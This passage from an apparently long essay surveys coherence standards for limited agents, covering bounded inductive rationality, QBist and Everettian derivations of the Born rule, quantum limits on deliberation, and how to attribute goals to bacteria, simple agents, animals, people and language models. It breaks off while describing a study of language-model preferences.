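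Demski pursued this hope in a forum post, but Garrabrant commented that he was not optimistic. Garrabrant agreed that logical induction is roughly probability theory for a reasoner with limited resources, and thought this was why a weakened Dutch book had helped. But he denied that naturalised decision theory is expected utility theory for an agent with limited resources. He thought the analogy, if it succeeded, would yield preferences over worlds that contain the agent. He considered this very far from a solution, and thought we could nearly obtain such preferences already by combining expected utility with logical induction.

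The five-and-ten problem supports him, since more computing time doesn't help the program that takes the five.

Demski replied that the foundations of expected utility were less secure than Garrabrant supposed. The Dutch book argument assumes that an agent chooses by expected utility, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent already has probabilities. Demski hoped that one argument could justify both probabilities and expected utility, and that the parts that could not be justified would suggest a more general theory.

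Another commenter doubted that arguments like von Neumann and Morgenstern's apply to naturalised agents at all, because they seem to assume unlimited computation and a "view from nowhere". The commenter warned against what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls an inscription error, in which a theorist imposes assumptions on a system and then treats them as discoveries about it. The commenter still thought it worth checking which of the arguments hold without unlimited computation and a view from nowhere.

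Demski next attempted a generalised Dutch book argument for Jeffrey's theory in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*. He conceded that such a modest result supported Scott Garrabrant's comment.

His derivation also shows why choices are harder to treat than credences. To show that an agent lost by a trade, we have to compare its position with the one it would have had without the trade. This is easy for a bet on the weather, because the weather would have been the same either way. But a trade may itself cause an event that might not have happened if the agent had refused. In such cases, Demski says that the agent regrets the trade only if it ends up no better off than in any outcome that might have followed a refusal.

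### Predictions about actions never taken

An agent could use a logical inductor's credences to calculate each option's expected utility, then choose the option with the highest. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reports that this approach fails because of a difficulty with counterfactuals that Garrabrant had identified.

An agent that chooses between the two bills every day might always take the five because it expects to get nothing if it takes the ten. A trader that knows better could bet that the ten will pay $10 if the agent takes it, but the bet is cancelled whenever the agent takes the five, so the trader never earns anything and the agent never loses anything in the market for its false prediction. As the agent becomes certain that it won't take the ten, its conditional credence becomes a ratio of two tiny prices, which the traders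 have little incentive to correct.

Occasional random choices would test the prediction, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require an agent to randomise. They also reject the usual measure of success in theories of learning by trial and error, which compares what an agent received with what its other options would have paid. They illustrate the difficulty with two options:

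- The first pays 0.5 for certain.
- The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it chooses the second.

If the agent takes the first option, the second seems to have been worth more. If it takes the second, it gets nothing and would have done better with the first. An agent that knew all this in advance and always took the better option would contradict itself, much as the engineer's announced prediction does. The theory therefore assigns a reward only to the option the agent actually takes.

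### Promises and tests

In each round, an agent in this theory chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward for taking it. Oesterheld and colleagues usually consider all hypotheses that a program can compute within some time limit. They call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

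1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tests that discredit it. A test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option. The sum of (reward − promise) over these tests must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting the hypothesis.

In the daily choice of bills, $10 counts as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5. An agent that always takes the five and estimates 0.5 breaks the second condition, because it has never tested the hypothesis "take the ten and get 1". If it tests this hypothesis, the reward always equals the promise, so the sum stays at zero and the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. Its estimate must therefore rise to 1. By the first condition, it must then earn an average of 1 in the long run, which requires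 taking the ten almost every time. A hypothesis that the ten pays nothing can't prevent this, because its promise is too low for the agent to have to consider it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction between its hypotheses. In one allowance scheme they suggest, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) on day n. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward.

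Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends the five and promises 0.5, while hypothesis 2 recommends the ten and promises 1. After four days, hypothesis 2 has received 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/12 + 1/16, or about 0.52, which is enough to win the auction. The agent takes the ten, and the reward of 1 lets hypothesis 2 win every auction from then on. If the ten had paid nothing, hypothesis 2 would have lost its savings, and the next two tests would have come around days 33 and 250. The agent never stops testing a false promise, but it does so less and less often.

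The theory also gives sensible answers about bets on the digits of π. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Bayesian decision theory recommends computing the digit, which may be impossible in practice. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.6 if it can't predict the digits better than chance. If the sure reward were 0.4, it would learn to take the bet.

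In the adversarial choice above, the agent learns to take the certain 0.5. It also learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing yields the promised reward whenever the agent tries it. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally side with evidential decision theory, so causal decision theorists will not accept the theory as a neutral standard. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though each considers only the current round, but the theory also allows them to settle on many other outcomes.

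A critic can use the second condition without saying what an untaken option would have paid. The agent that always takes the five keeps rejecting a better offer without ever checking it. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues described in 2025 escape this criticism because their theory doesn't require them to test their predictions about the ten. Unlike those agents, the auction can run on an ordinary computer.

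But the auction has to use more computation than the hypotheses it judges. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a certain order of running time can't run within that order. Their second condition also lets an agent ignore a good hypothesis for any finite number of rounds. Logical induction has the same weakness when applied to an agent with a limited life.

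Testing hypotheses can also be dangerous. If a hypothesis predicts a high enough reward for jumping off a cliff, the agent must eventually jump to test it. The theory covers only the reward in the current round and assumes that there will always be another round, which a physical agent can't take for granted. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent's estimates fit together as probabilities should. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could.

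### Standards for limited people

Philosophers have developed other standards with people in mind. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) accepts Bayesian theory for an agent who has formed a judgement about everything relevant to a decision and thought through all the implications. People rarely manage this, so he wants a theory of how agents with limited time and skill should reason, not a psychological account of how they do. His theory still imposes consistency conditions, but it allows for possibilities an agent hasn't thought of and for imprecise credences, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". He bases this partly on a requirement that Jeffrey also proposed, that an agent could fill the gaps in her preferences coherently.

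That requirement alone doesn't help with π, because no fully coherent set of credences can include a credence of 0.1 in the digit. We would first have to relax the standard of coherence, perhaps by admitting labellings with undetected errors, as logical induction does.

Neth's *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (2023) studies agents who have some irrational preferences or are unsure how they will respond to evidence. Standard representation theorems assign no credences to someone with cyclic preferences, which makes it hard to advise her. Neth instead starts with simple comparisons. If an agent is indifferent between betting on sun and betting on rain, and thinks one or the other must happen, she has credence 0.5 in each. He proves that, under fairly weak conditions, such comparisons determine all her credences even if many of her other preferences are irrational. A critic can then say what she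 believes without assuming that all her preferences are rational.

His other agents cast doubt on the idea that refusing free information is a sign of irrationality. According to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, a rational agent should always accept free information before making a decision. But a teacher may prefer not to know whose essay she is grading, because the name might influence her more than it should. Good's theorem applies only to agents who are certain to update correctly, so it does not cover her.

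Neth argues that this uncertainty can also make it reasonable to make a series of choices that together guarantee a loss. He compares such choices to buying insurance. Suppose the teacher pays a dollar for a policy that compensates her if she misjudges tomorrow's evidence. If she judges it perfectly, she loses the dollar whatever the evidence is, but buying the policy may still have been sensible. She can't foresee the loss, although an observer who knows how she will reason can.

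Computer scientists have also proposed judging an agent's program instead of its beliefs or individual choices. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) defends this approach. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in its environment. Unlike logical induction, this standard applies to agents with finite lives. If a chess program spends most of its time on the opening move, a critic can point to another program that would win more games on the same computer.

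The program that takes the five also fails this standard. But finding the best program for a machine is usually much harder than running a reasonable one. Oesterheld and colleagues object that the approach moves the decision from the agent to its designer, who may face the same paradoxes of self-reference.

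## An agent who uses quantum theory

The rain bettor's credences conflict whatever the laws of nature are. Some physicists think quantum theory adds a further coherence condition, one that agents should meet only because of what the world is like. Others instead use conditions on rational preference to explain the probabilities in quantum theory.

### From states to probabilities

An electron has a property called spin. A physicist can measure it along any direction, and she always gets one of two results, "up" or "down". Quantum theory usually doesn't determine which one she will get. It describes the electron with a quantum state, which gives each possible result a number called an amplitude. According to the Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. If the amplitudes for up and down are √(2/3) and √(1/3), the probabilities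 are 2/3 and 1/3. Amplitudes can also be negative or complex, so two states may give the same probabilities for one measurement and different ones for another.

Experiments confirm the rule extremely well, but physicists disagree about what it means. On the usual textbook reading, the state is a fact about the electron, and the rule uses it to calculate the chance of each result.

### States as credences

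QBism, originally short for "Quantum Bayesianism", rejects this reading and takes a quantum state to be one agent's credences about what she would experience if she acted on a system. Two physicists can therefore assign different states to the same electron without either being wrong. *Quantum-Bayesian Coherence* (Fuchs and Schack 2013) describes the Born rule as an empirical addition to Bayesian reasoning, a norm that goes beyond avoiding Dutch books.

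Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, illustrate this with spin measurements along three perpendicular directions, x, y and z, with up scored as 1 and down as −1. A physicist can't make all three measurements together, and the axioms of probability don't connect her expectations for separate experiments. But if she expects average scores of 0.6, 0 and 0.6, then by the Born rule she should expect (0.6 + 0.6)/√2, or about 0.85, along the direction halfway between x and z. The rule also rules out expecting 0.9 along all three, because she would then have to expect about 1.56 along the diagonal between them, and no average of 1s and −1s can exceed 1.

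If she finds 0.85 hard to believe, she may revise it or any of the other three numbers. The rule therefore works much like Savage's postulates, which he used to find a conflict before choosing for himself what to change. Fuchs and Stacey acknowledge that the conflict here, unlike Savage's, is between the agent's wish to do well in the world and the world's actual character, so it isn't purely logical.

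### The rule in terms of credences

QBists can also state the rule without mentioning quantum states. They use a reference measurement, whose probabilities are enough to determine the whole state. Let d be the largest number of states of the system that one measurement can tell apart without error. For spin, d is 2. The most convenient reference measurement has d² possible results, arranged symmetrically. (Its full name is a symmetric informationally complete measurement, or SIC.)

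The physicist considers two experiments. In the two-stage experiment, she sends the electron through the reference device and then makes a second measurement. In the direct experiment, she makes only the second measurement. Her credences are:

- P(i), that the reference device would give result i;
- R(j|i), that the second measurement would give result j if the device had given i;
- Q(j), that the second measurement would give j in the direct experiment.

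For the two-stage experiment, the axioms of probability imply the law of total probability. Her credence in j, whatever the device shows, should be

S(j) = Σ P(i)R(j|i),

where Σ means adding up over all d² results i. For the direct experiment, the Born rule becomes

Q(j) = Σ [(d + 1)P(i) − 1/d]R(j|i).

When d is 2, the expression in brackets is 3P(i) − 1/2. Suppose P is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) and R is (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

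| Reference result | P | R | P × R | 3P − 1/2 | (3P − 1/2) × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the electron starts in the state the device leaves behind when it shows result 1, and the second measurement tests for that state. The classical sum gives a probability of 2/3 that the electron passes the test, and the quantum rule gives 1. If she tests the electron directly, it is certain to pass. If she uses the device first, half the time the device shows result 1 and leaves the electron's state unchanged. Otherwise the device puts the electron into one of three other states, and in each of these the electron has a 1/3 chance of passing.

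The law of total probability therefore holds, because 2/3 is the right answer for the two-stage experiment. It would also be right for the direct experiment if the electron already carried one of the four results and the device merely revealed it. But she doesn't make the reference measurement in the direct experiment, and according to QBists, a measurement that isn't made has no result to sum over.

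The weights 3P − 1/2 always add to 1, but they aren't probabilities, because some can be negative. Suppose she were certain that the device would show result 1. Her credences (1, 0, 0, 0) satisfy the axioms, but the weights are 5/2, −1/2, −1/2 and −1/2, and Q is 2, which exceeds 1. More generally, the Born rule forbids a credence above 1/2 in any result of this reference measurement.

Nobody has proved that a symmetric reference measurement exists for every d. Fuchs and Stacey report that mathematicians and physicists have found one for every d from 2 to 196 and for some larger values. For any d without one, a less tidy formula can be used instead.

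### A Dutch book with physical premises

An ordinary Dutch book can't connect the two experiments, since a ticket on the reference result is void if nobody makes that measurement. DeBrota, Fuchs and colleagues (2020), in *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence*, close the gap with four assumptions about the physical world:

1. There is a reference device for which P and R determine Q, with no further information.
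2. Every set of credences about the device is permissible unless it breaks certain limits on how alike or unlike two permissible sets can be.
3. The permissible region around equal credences is as large as the axioms of probability allow.
4. The device needs at least d² possible results.

They prove that an agent who accepts these assumptions and avoids Dutch books must use the Born rule. A classical system would need only d results, and the rule would then reduce to the law of total probability. So the rule differs from the classical law because of the assumption about d² results, which nobody could establish by reflecting on coherence.

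In the Dutch book, the physicist announces P and R and says she accepts the rule. A bookmaker calculates Q and offers to buy a ticket from her that pays $1 if she later announces the values he calculated. She hasn't done the sum yet, so she sells it for less than $1. When she does the sum, she announces Q and has to pay the $1. This Dutch book is strange because the bookmaker profits from an unfinished calculation, whatever the electron does. The bet against the woman who hadn't computed a distant digit of π was much the same. A physicist who rejected the four assumptions would not face this sure loss. She would probably lose money betting on electrons, but only because she was wrong about them.

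In QBism, then, physics constrains the agent. Coherence alone would never have led anyone to the Born rule.

The constraint also leaves the agent free to start from odd credences, just as the probability axioms permit near-certainty of rain over the Sahara. Even a credence of 1 doesn't guarantee that an event will happen, and Fuchs and Stacey compare it to a person's complete confidence that a partner will never cheat. Yet physicists who prepare electrons in the same way agree closely about the probabilities. QBists can partly explain this with a quantum version of de Finetti's theorem about chance, which helps show how people who learn from the same data come to agree. They don't explain why the data fit the rule, except by appealing to the character of the world.

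QBism also leaves the agent outside the physical description, though she can apply the theory to anything around her, including other people. In Eugene Wigner's thought experiment, a friend measures an electron in a sealed laboratory and sees "up", while Wigner, outside, still assigns the laboratory a state that includes both results. QBists see no contradiction, because each state expresses the expectations of the person who assigns it. But neither Wigner nor his friend uses the theory to describe their own choosing. Like Jessica Taylor, QBists start from an agent rather than deriving one from physics.

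### Betting in a branching universe

Hugh Everett's interpretation, published in 1957, includes the agent in the physical description. The quantum state describes the whole universe and evolves by a deterministic law. When the physicist measures a spin, the universe branches, and she sees "up" in some branches and "down" in others. The Born rule treats a branch's weight, the square of the size of its amplitude, as a probability. But if both results are certain to occur, it isn't clear what the weight is the probability of.

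In 1999, David Deutsch used decision theory to argue that a rational agent who knows the weights must bet as if they were probabilities. Several critics, including two founders of QBism, found a flaw in his proof. Wallace, in *Everettian Rationality*, replied that the flaw disappears if we assume Everett's interpretation from the start.

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, then gave a rigorous version. It assumes that the agent can perform certain acts, such as erasing the record of a result, and that her preferences meet these conditions:

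- **Ordering.** She ranks all the available acts consistently.
- **Consistency over time.** If all her future selves would prefer one way of continuing to another, so does she.
- **Indifference to branching.** She doesn't mind extra branching that changes nobody's reward.
- **Dependence on the physical state.** She cares about the state an act produces, not about how anyone describes the act.
- **Continuity.** Very small changes to two acts don't reverse her preference between them.

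The proof has four main steps.

1. Suppose "up" and "down" each have weight 1/2. Bet A pays a prize on up and bet B pays it on down. If she erases the record of the result after the payment, both bets leave the universe in the same state, with the prize in half the weight. She doesn't mind the erasure, so she must be indifferent between A and B.
2. Suppose bet C pays the prize in a branch of weight 2/3. A further measurement could split that branch into two branches of weight 1/3 without changing anyone's reward. C then matches bet D, which has three branches of equal weight and pays in two of them. So she must be indifferent between C and D.
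3. By the same method, she must be indifferent between any two acts that give each reward the same total weight. If only two rewards are possible, she must prefer the act that gives more weight to the better one.
4. She assigns utilities as in the example of the three holidays, with weights in place of chances. It follows that she ranks acts by expected utility, calculated with the weights.

*Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) notes that in Deutsch's argument the state of the system fixes the values of the agent's probabilities. This goes further than Savage's theorem, which allows an agent to have credence 0.99 that an apparently fair coin will land heads.

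### Whether the axioms assume the answer

An obvious rival rule gives every branch the same probability. Suppose a measurement has two possible results, up and down, and the agent wins a prize if the result is up. Someone who counts branches gives the prize a probability of 1/2. But if the winner will then make another two-way measurement, two of the three final branches contain the prize, and its probability rises to 2/3. Wallace objects that the agent would then want her winning self to make a measurement which that self has no interest in making. He adds that there is no definite number of branches, because the count depends on how finely we describe the world.

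The point about numbers is stronger, since nobody can follow a rule that relies on a count that doesn't exist. But a person who thinks two happy successors are better than one would reject indifference to branching from the start. Wallace can tell her that her preference is impossible to act on, but this doesn't show that it conflicts with her other preferences. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) describes a new form of branch counting, proposed by Simon Saunders, that gives equal probabilities to branches of equal amplitude, and objects that this rule doesn't follow from the core postulates of quantum mechanics.

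Huw Price suggested that an agent might treat her successors as a just ruler treats subjects, and refuse to let one suffer for the benefit of the rest. Wallace answers that the agent can express most of this concern by assigning suffering a very low utility. If she refuses no matter how small the weight of the branch where one suffers, she violates continuity. But it's hard to show that this preference fails by her own standards, just as it is for the trader who would spend her fortune to reduce a tiny risk of death.

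Another charge of circularity concerns the branches. They arise through decoherence, in which a system's interaction with its surroundings suppresses interference between parts of its state. The suppression is never complete, and physicists ignore the small remaining terms because their amplitude is tiny. According to *Decoherence and Probability* (2024), Wojciech Zurek and David Baker objected that the derivation needs decoherence before there can be an agent to place bets, while Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault argued that decoherence needs a stronger notion of probability than betting can supply. *Incoherent?* (2025) agrees that using the Deutsch–Wallace theorem to justify ignoring the small terms would be circular. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that one can't dismiss branches with freakish results as improbable while trying to establish what probability is.

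A defender can reply that a tiny amplitude makes only a tiny difference to the physical state, whatever the amplitude means for betting. This may be enough to pick out the branches, but we would still need a reason why an agent should care less about a successor whose branch has a small weight.

An Everettian could also just postulate the Born rule. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) defends this by pointing out that theories in which each measurement has one random result postulate their probabilities too. This is a fair reply, but postulating the rule gives up the claim that rationality explains it.

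### Choosing when every result occurs

In Wallace's model, choice makes sense even if every result occurs, though some critics disagree. The agent chooses a bet before the branching that matters. Different bets put gains and losses in branches of different weights, and she can prefer one pattern to another. A sceptic might object that only copies of her will benefit. Wallace answers that everyone who plans ahead acts for a future self, and that having several future selves is no reason to care less about them.

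Since the universe evolves deterministically, its state and laws allow the agent only one bet. Wallace regards this as the old problem of free will, and says we can still ask which strategies are rational even if the agent isn't free to choose hers.

Meir Hemmo and Itamar Pitowsky raised a different problem. An agent who learns from experiments knows that some of her successors will see unrepresentative results and draw the wrong conclusions. Wallace compares this with a government that claims to watch only one Briton in ten million, chosen at random. Anyone who discovers that she is being watched should conclude that the government is probably lying. If it is telling the truth, five or six people will be misled, but drawing that conclusion is still a sensible policy. The comparison helps up to a point, but the policy is sensible for each Briton because she is unlikely to be one of those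 misled, and in Everett's universe a small weight has to take the place of that low probability.

In the Deutsch–Wallace programme, coherence plays a limited role in explaining physics. If the proof succeeds, it shows why weights should guide an agent's bets. The weights themselves come from the quantum state, and Wallace leaves the question of how observed frequencies support the theory to other work. He also thinks the symmetries of the state are the core of the argument. When two results have equal weights, for instance, the agent is indifferent between betting on one or the other because swapping them changes nothing physical that she cares about.

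### What deliberation requires of matter

QBists and Everettians both assume that there are agents who bet. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that no purely quantum system, meaning one without decoherence or random collapse of its state, can do all three things an agent must do: build a model of the world, use it to evaluate different acts, and reliably perform the act with the highest expected utility.

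Adlam and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus. She gathers information about the weather and the bus, makes a copy of her world-model for each act, and uses each copy to work out what would follow from that act. They call this copying "perhaps our most important assumption".

Quantum theory forbids a machine that copies every unknown state. Suppose a machine turns one "up" electron into two and one "down" electron into two. Quantum evolution is linear, so given an electron with amplitudes a for up and b for down, the machine produces a pair with amplitude a for "both up" and b for "both down". Two independent copies would instead have these amplitudes:

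| | Second electron up | Second electron down |
|---|---|---|
| First electron up | a² | ab |
| First electron down | ab | b² |

The two results match only if a or b is zero. A machine that copies "up" and "down" perfectly therefore fails for every state that combines them.

The agent could move a state from its surroundings into its memory, but its model would then describe a state that is no longer there. Imperfect copying doesn't help much. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a random guess averages 1/2, the best general method scores 5/6 for two copies, and the score falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows.

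Adlam and colleagues also consider surroundings that contain many identical states, so that the agent can use spare ones to model each act. They prove that even then, no quantum operation on the results will always select the better act. In one of their examples, the agent wants an electron to pass a test, which it would currently pass with probability 0.75. The agent can leave the electron alone or flip it. It tries each act on a spare electron and lets the results control what it does to the real one. This lowers the probability of passing to 0.625, so the agent would have done better to leave the electron alone without deliberating.

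This proof covers only an agent that has one spare for each act and must choose the better act every time. With many spares, a quantum process could estimate the state and choose the better act nearly always, except when the two acts were almost equally good. Since the third condition requires reliability, not perfection, the argument is stronger for surroundings without spares.

It also matters whether deliberation requires copies. A thermostat, or a table that lists an act for every input, needs only one calculation at a time. Adlam and colleagues reply that such a table would be impossibly large in a complicated world and of little use for new goals. They cite proofs by Jonathan Richens and others that sufficiently capable systems must contain a model of their environment. But a system could use one model repeatedly, as a person might work through two plans on the same map. Adlam and colleagues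 answer that a quantum system would have to undo the first calculation before starting the second, which would erase the answer. This is a good reply when the answer is an unknown quantum state, because the agent can't copy it before resetting the model. It wouldn't apply to FixDT's robot, which acts by settling on a credence and doesn't compare separate models of its options. However, the robot may not count as an agent under Adlam and colleagues' definition.

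None of this rules out ordinary agents, because decoherence keeps the objects around us in states of a known kind, which can be copied freely. Adlam and colleagues therefore accept that agents can exist in Everett's branches. On this account, physics constrains agents more directly than it does in QBism, because it limits which systems can deliberate at all. But QBists could not accept this account of where agents come from. Fuchs and Stacey regard decoherence as a judgement that an agent makes, so on their view it can't be what first makes agents possible.

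## A bacterium, an animal and a language model judged for coherence

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell asked which physical systems can deliberate. Anyone who criticizes a system as incoherent also has to know whether it has preferences and what they are, and most physical systems can't report preferences.

An *E. coli* bacterium swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. When the sugar concentration around it has been rising, it tumbles less often, so on the whole it drifts towards food. John Wentworth, who wanted to define probability without reference to anyone's point of view, asks in what sense this bacterium approximates an expected utility maximiser and a rock doesn't. He wants an answer that makes falsifiable predictions about the bacterium.

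He suggests looking at trade-offs, much as financiers work out probabilities from prices. If a ticket that pays $1 when a share ends the month above $100 sells for 30 cents, the market behaves roughly as if the chance were 0.3, whatever the individual traders believe. A bacterium trades time and energy for sugar. Suppose it spends three extra minutes swimming to get one more unit of sugar in one pond, but passes up a unit in another pond that would have taken one minute. If it had skipped the first unit and taken the second, it would have had the same amount of sugar and saved two minutes. If no such rearrangement would save it anything, it behaves as if it had a fixed exchange rate between sugar and time, and we can treat that rate as part of its utility function. The bacterium doesn't need separate parts for forming beliefs and making choices. A rock doesn't give up one thing to get another,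 so it has no exchange rate.

This is a promising way to separate the two, but we had to assume that sugar and time are what matter to the bacterium. Definitions of agency don't specify what matters to an agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts all living organisms, including bacteria, as agents, but its working definition allows any agent to have any goal. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, treats agency as a matter of degree, which fits the bacterium well but doesn't establish what it is trying to do.

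### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose we put no limits on what a system might care about. A machine holds an apple. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a banana, then another cent to swap the banana back. It seems to have wasted two cents, but we can describe it as a perfect maximiser of utility:

| What the machine could do | What it ends up with | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the apple | Apple | 0 |
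| Swap once | Banana, 1 cent less | 0 |
| Swap and swap back | Apple, 2 cents less | 1 |

The last column gives utilities to whole histories, not to what the machine has at the end. We can do this for any system by giving utility 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. This is the triviality objection, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has raised against attempts to predict from coherence alone that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. Shah's example is a robot that merely twitches. Some utility function makes each twitch the best thing it could have done, but the robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, a goal that might lead it to stockpile spare parts.

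If every system maximises something, no behaviour can show that a system is incoherent. The trader's cycle of university contracts disappeared in the same way when we treated "C when the alternative is A" as a different option from "C when the alternative is B".

We can restore some content by limiting what the utility function may depend on. If the machine cares only about the fruit and money it has at the end, and prefers more money to less when the fruit is the same, then keeping the apple is better than swapping twice, so no utility function of this kind fits what it did. But the limit is a substantial assumption about the machine. People often care about how things came about, for instance whether they kept a promise, and a critic who considered only where they ended up would find faults that weren't there.

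Another way is to consider the length of the description. A hundred random twitches to the left or right take about a hundred bits to write down. A utility function that rewards exactly those twitches has to contain the same list, so it adds no information. "It wants to win at go" is much shorter than a list of a strong program's moves, and we can also use it to predict moves we haven't seen. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies to Shah along these lines. It grants that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, but argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you.

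### Agents and devices

We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance when we predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We take the physical stance when we predict it from its construction and the laws of physics. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg show how to calculate which stance to take.

They describe a system as a device if they specify directly how it responds to each input, and as an agent if they specify a goal and assume that it usually takes the best action for that goal. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device descriptions, and G its probability averaged over all the agent descriptions. If an observer starts with equal credence in the two kinds of description, her credence that the system is an agent should be

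G / (G + D).

The test used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world responds only to its last move and what is in front of it. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons, and may sometimes make a wrong move.

| What the triangle did | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | About four in a billion |
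| Went straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would do | Almost 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Almost 0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The triangle that wasted thirty steps still counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple set of reactions would have got it there. So a system can behave far from optimally and still have a goal we can criticise it by. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps a single goal, the device description fitted better. When they allowed the goal to change, the agent description fitted much better. A critic who missed the change would have concluded that the triangle pursued its goal very badly or had no goal at all.

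The results depend on the descriptions available. For example, avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, though someone might say the triangle by the walls wanted to do that. The triangle that moved at random fits neither description well, yet the formula divides all the probability between them. The agent descriptions also assume that the triangle knows the map, so this experiment can't distinguish a strange goal from a false belief. The advantage of the agent description is also limited, because if devices can be any computer program, one of them contains a general method for planning, and any agent can be described as that program plus a goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against such a description.

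In 2024, Simon McGregor, the pseudonymous timorl and Nathaniel Virgo took a different approach to the intentional stance, asking when we may interpret a system as having a state that combines beliefs and goals. Combining them makes sense because we often can't infer the two separately from behaviour. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or think it is unlikely but hate getting wet.

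They prove that every system has an interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. All deterministic systems, and only those, have an interpretation that completely determines their behaviour. A rock that always does the same thing therefore has one, while a bacterium that tumbles at random doesn't. This result makes the triviality objection precise, and it means that an interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals is no evidence that a system is special. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues is more useful to a critic because it compares such an interpretation with a rival.

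### Jays, bees and students

The problem is less sharp for animals and people, since few of us doubt that a jay wants food. In an experiment the biologist Thomas Waite reported in 2001, grey jays chose between one raisin placed 28 centimetres inside a wire tube, two at 42 centimetres and three at 56 centimetres. They preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but did not prefer one to three. In 1994, Sharoni Shafir had found intransitive choices in some honeybees visiting artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar.

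The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment on people in 1969. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed the chances of winning as shaded parts of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look about equally likely to win. He expected people to choose by the prize when comparing neighbours, and so to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. The difference in chances between A and E is easy to see, so he expected them to prefer E to A. From 18 students he selected eight who had shown signs of this pattern in a first session, and offered each every pair twenty times. Most of the eight chose as he had predicted. When he interviewed them afterwards, none had noticed the cycle, and some denied that they could have chosen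 that way. They apparently accepted transitivity as a standard, so the criticism applied to them by their own standard. But because Tversky picked people who were likely to produce cycles, we can't infer from his experiment how common cycles are.

It also isn't clear that the students ever had a cycle of preferences. People often choose differently when they face the same pair again, and Tversky counted someone as preferring A to B if she chose A more than half the time. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober pointed out that this can create cycles out of perfectly transitive preferences. Suppose a woman's ranking changes with her mood, and she spends a third of her time in each of three moods:

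- A first, then B, then C;
- B first, then C, then A;
- C first, then A, then B.

She will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her preferences are never cyclic at any one time.

Changing moods still can't explain every set of proportions. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each mood satisfies at most two of the three, and the three proportions can add up to at most 2. In this example they add up to exactly 2. If each were 0.75, they would add up to 2.25, and no mixture of transitive rankings could account for them. Regenwetter and his colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies of people and animals, and found many of them consistent with transitive preferences.

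The woman is more like the bettor who will believe something different tomorrow than like someone whose preferences conflict now. A critic could still complain that she keeps changing her mind, and a trader who met her in the right moods could take her money.

### Language models choosing between outcomes

Developers train a language model on a great deal of text to continue a passage, and then train it further to answer questions helpfully. Unlike a jay, it can choose between almost any two things we can describe. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked which state of the world the model preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders and counted how often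 the model chose each outcome.
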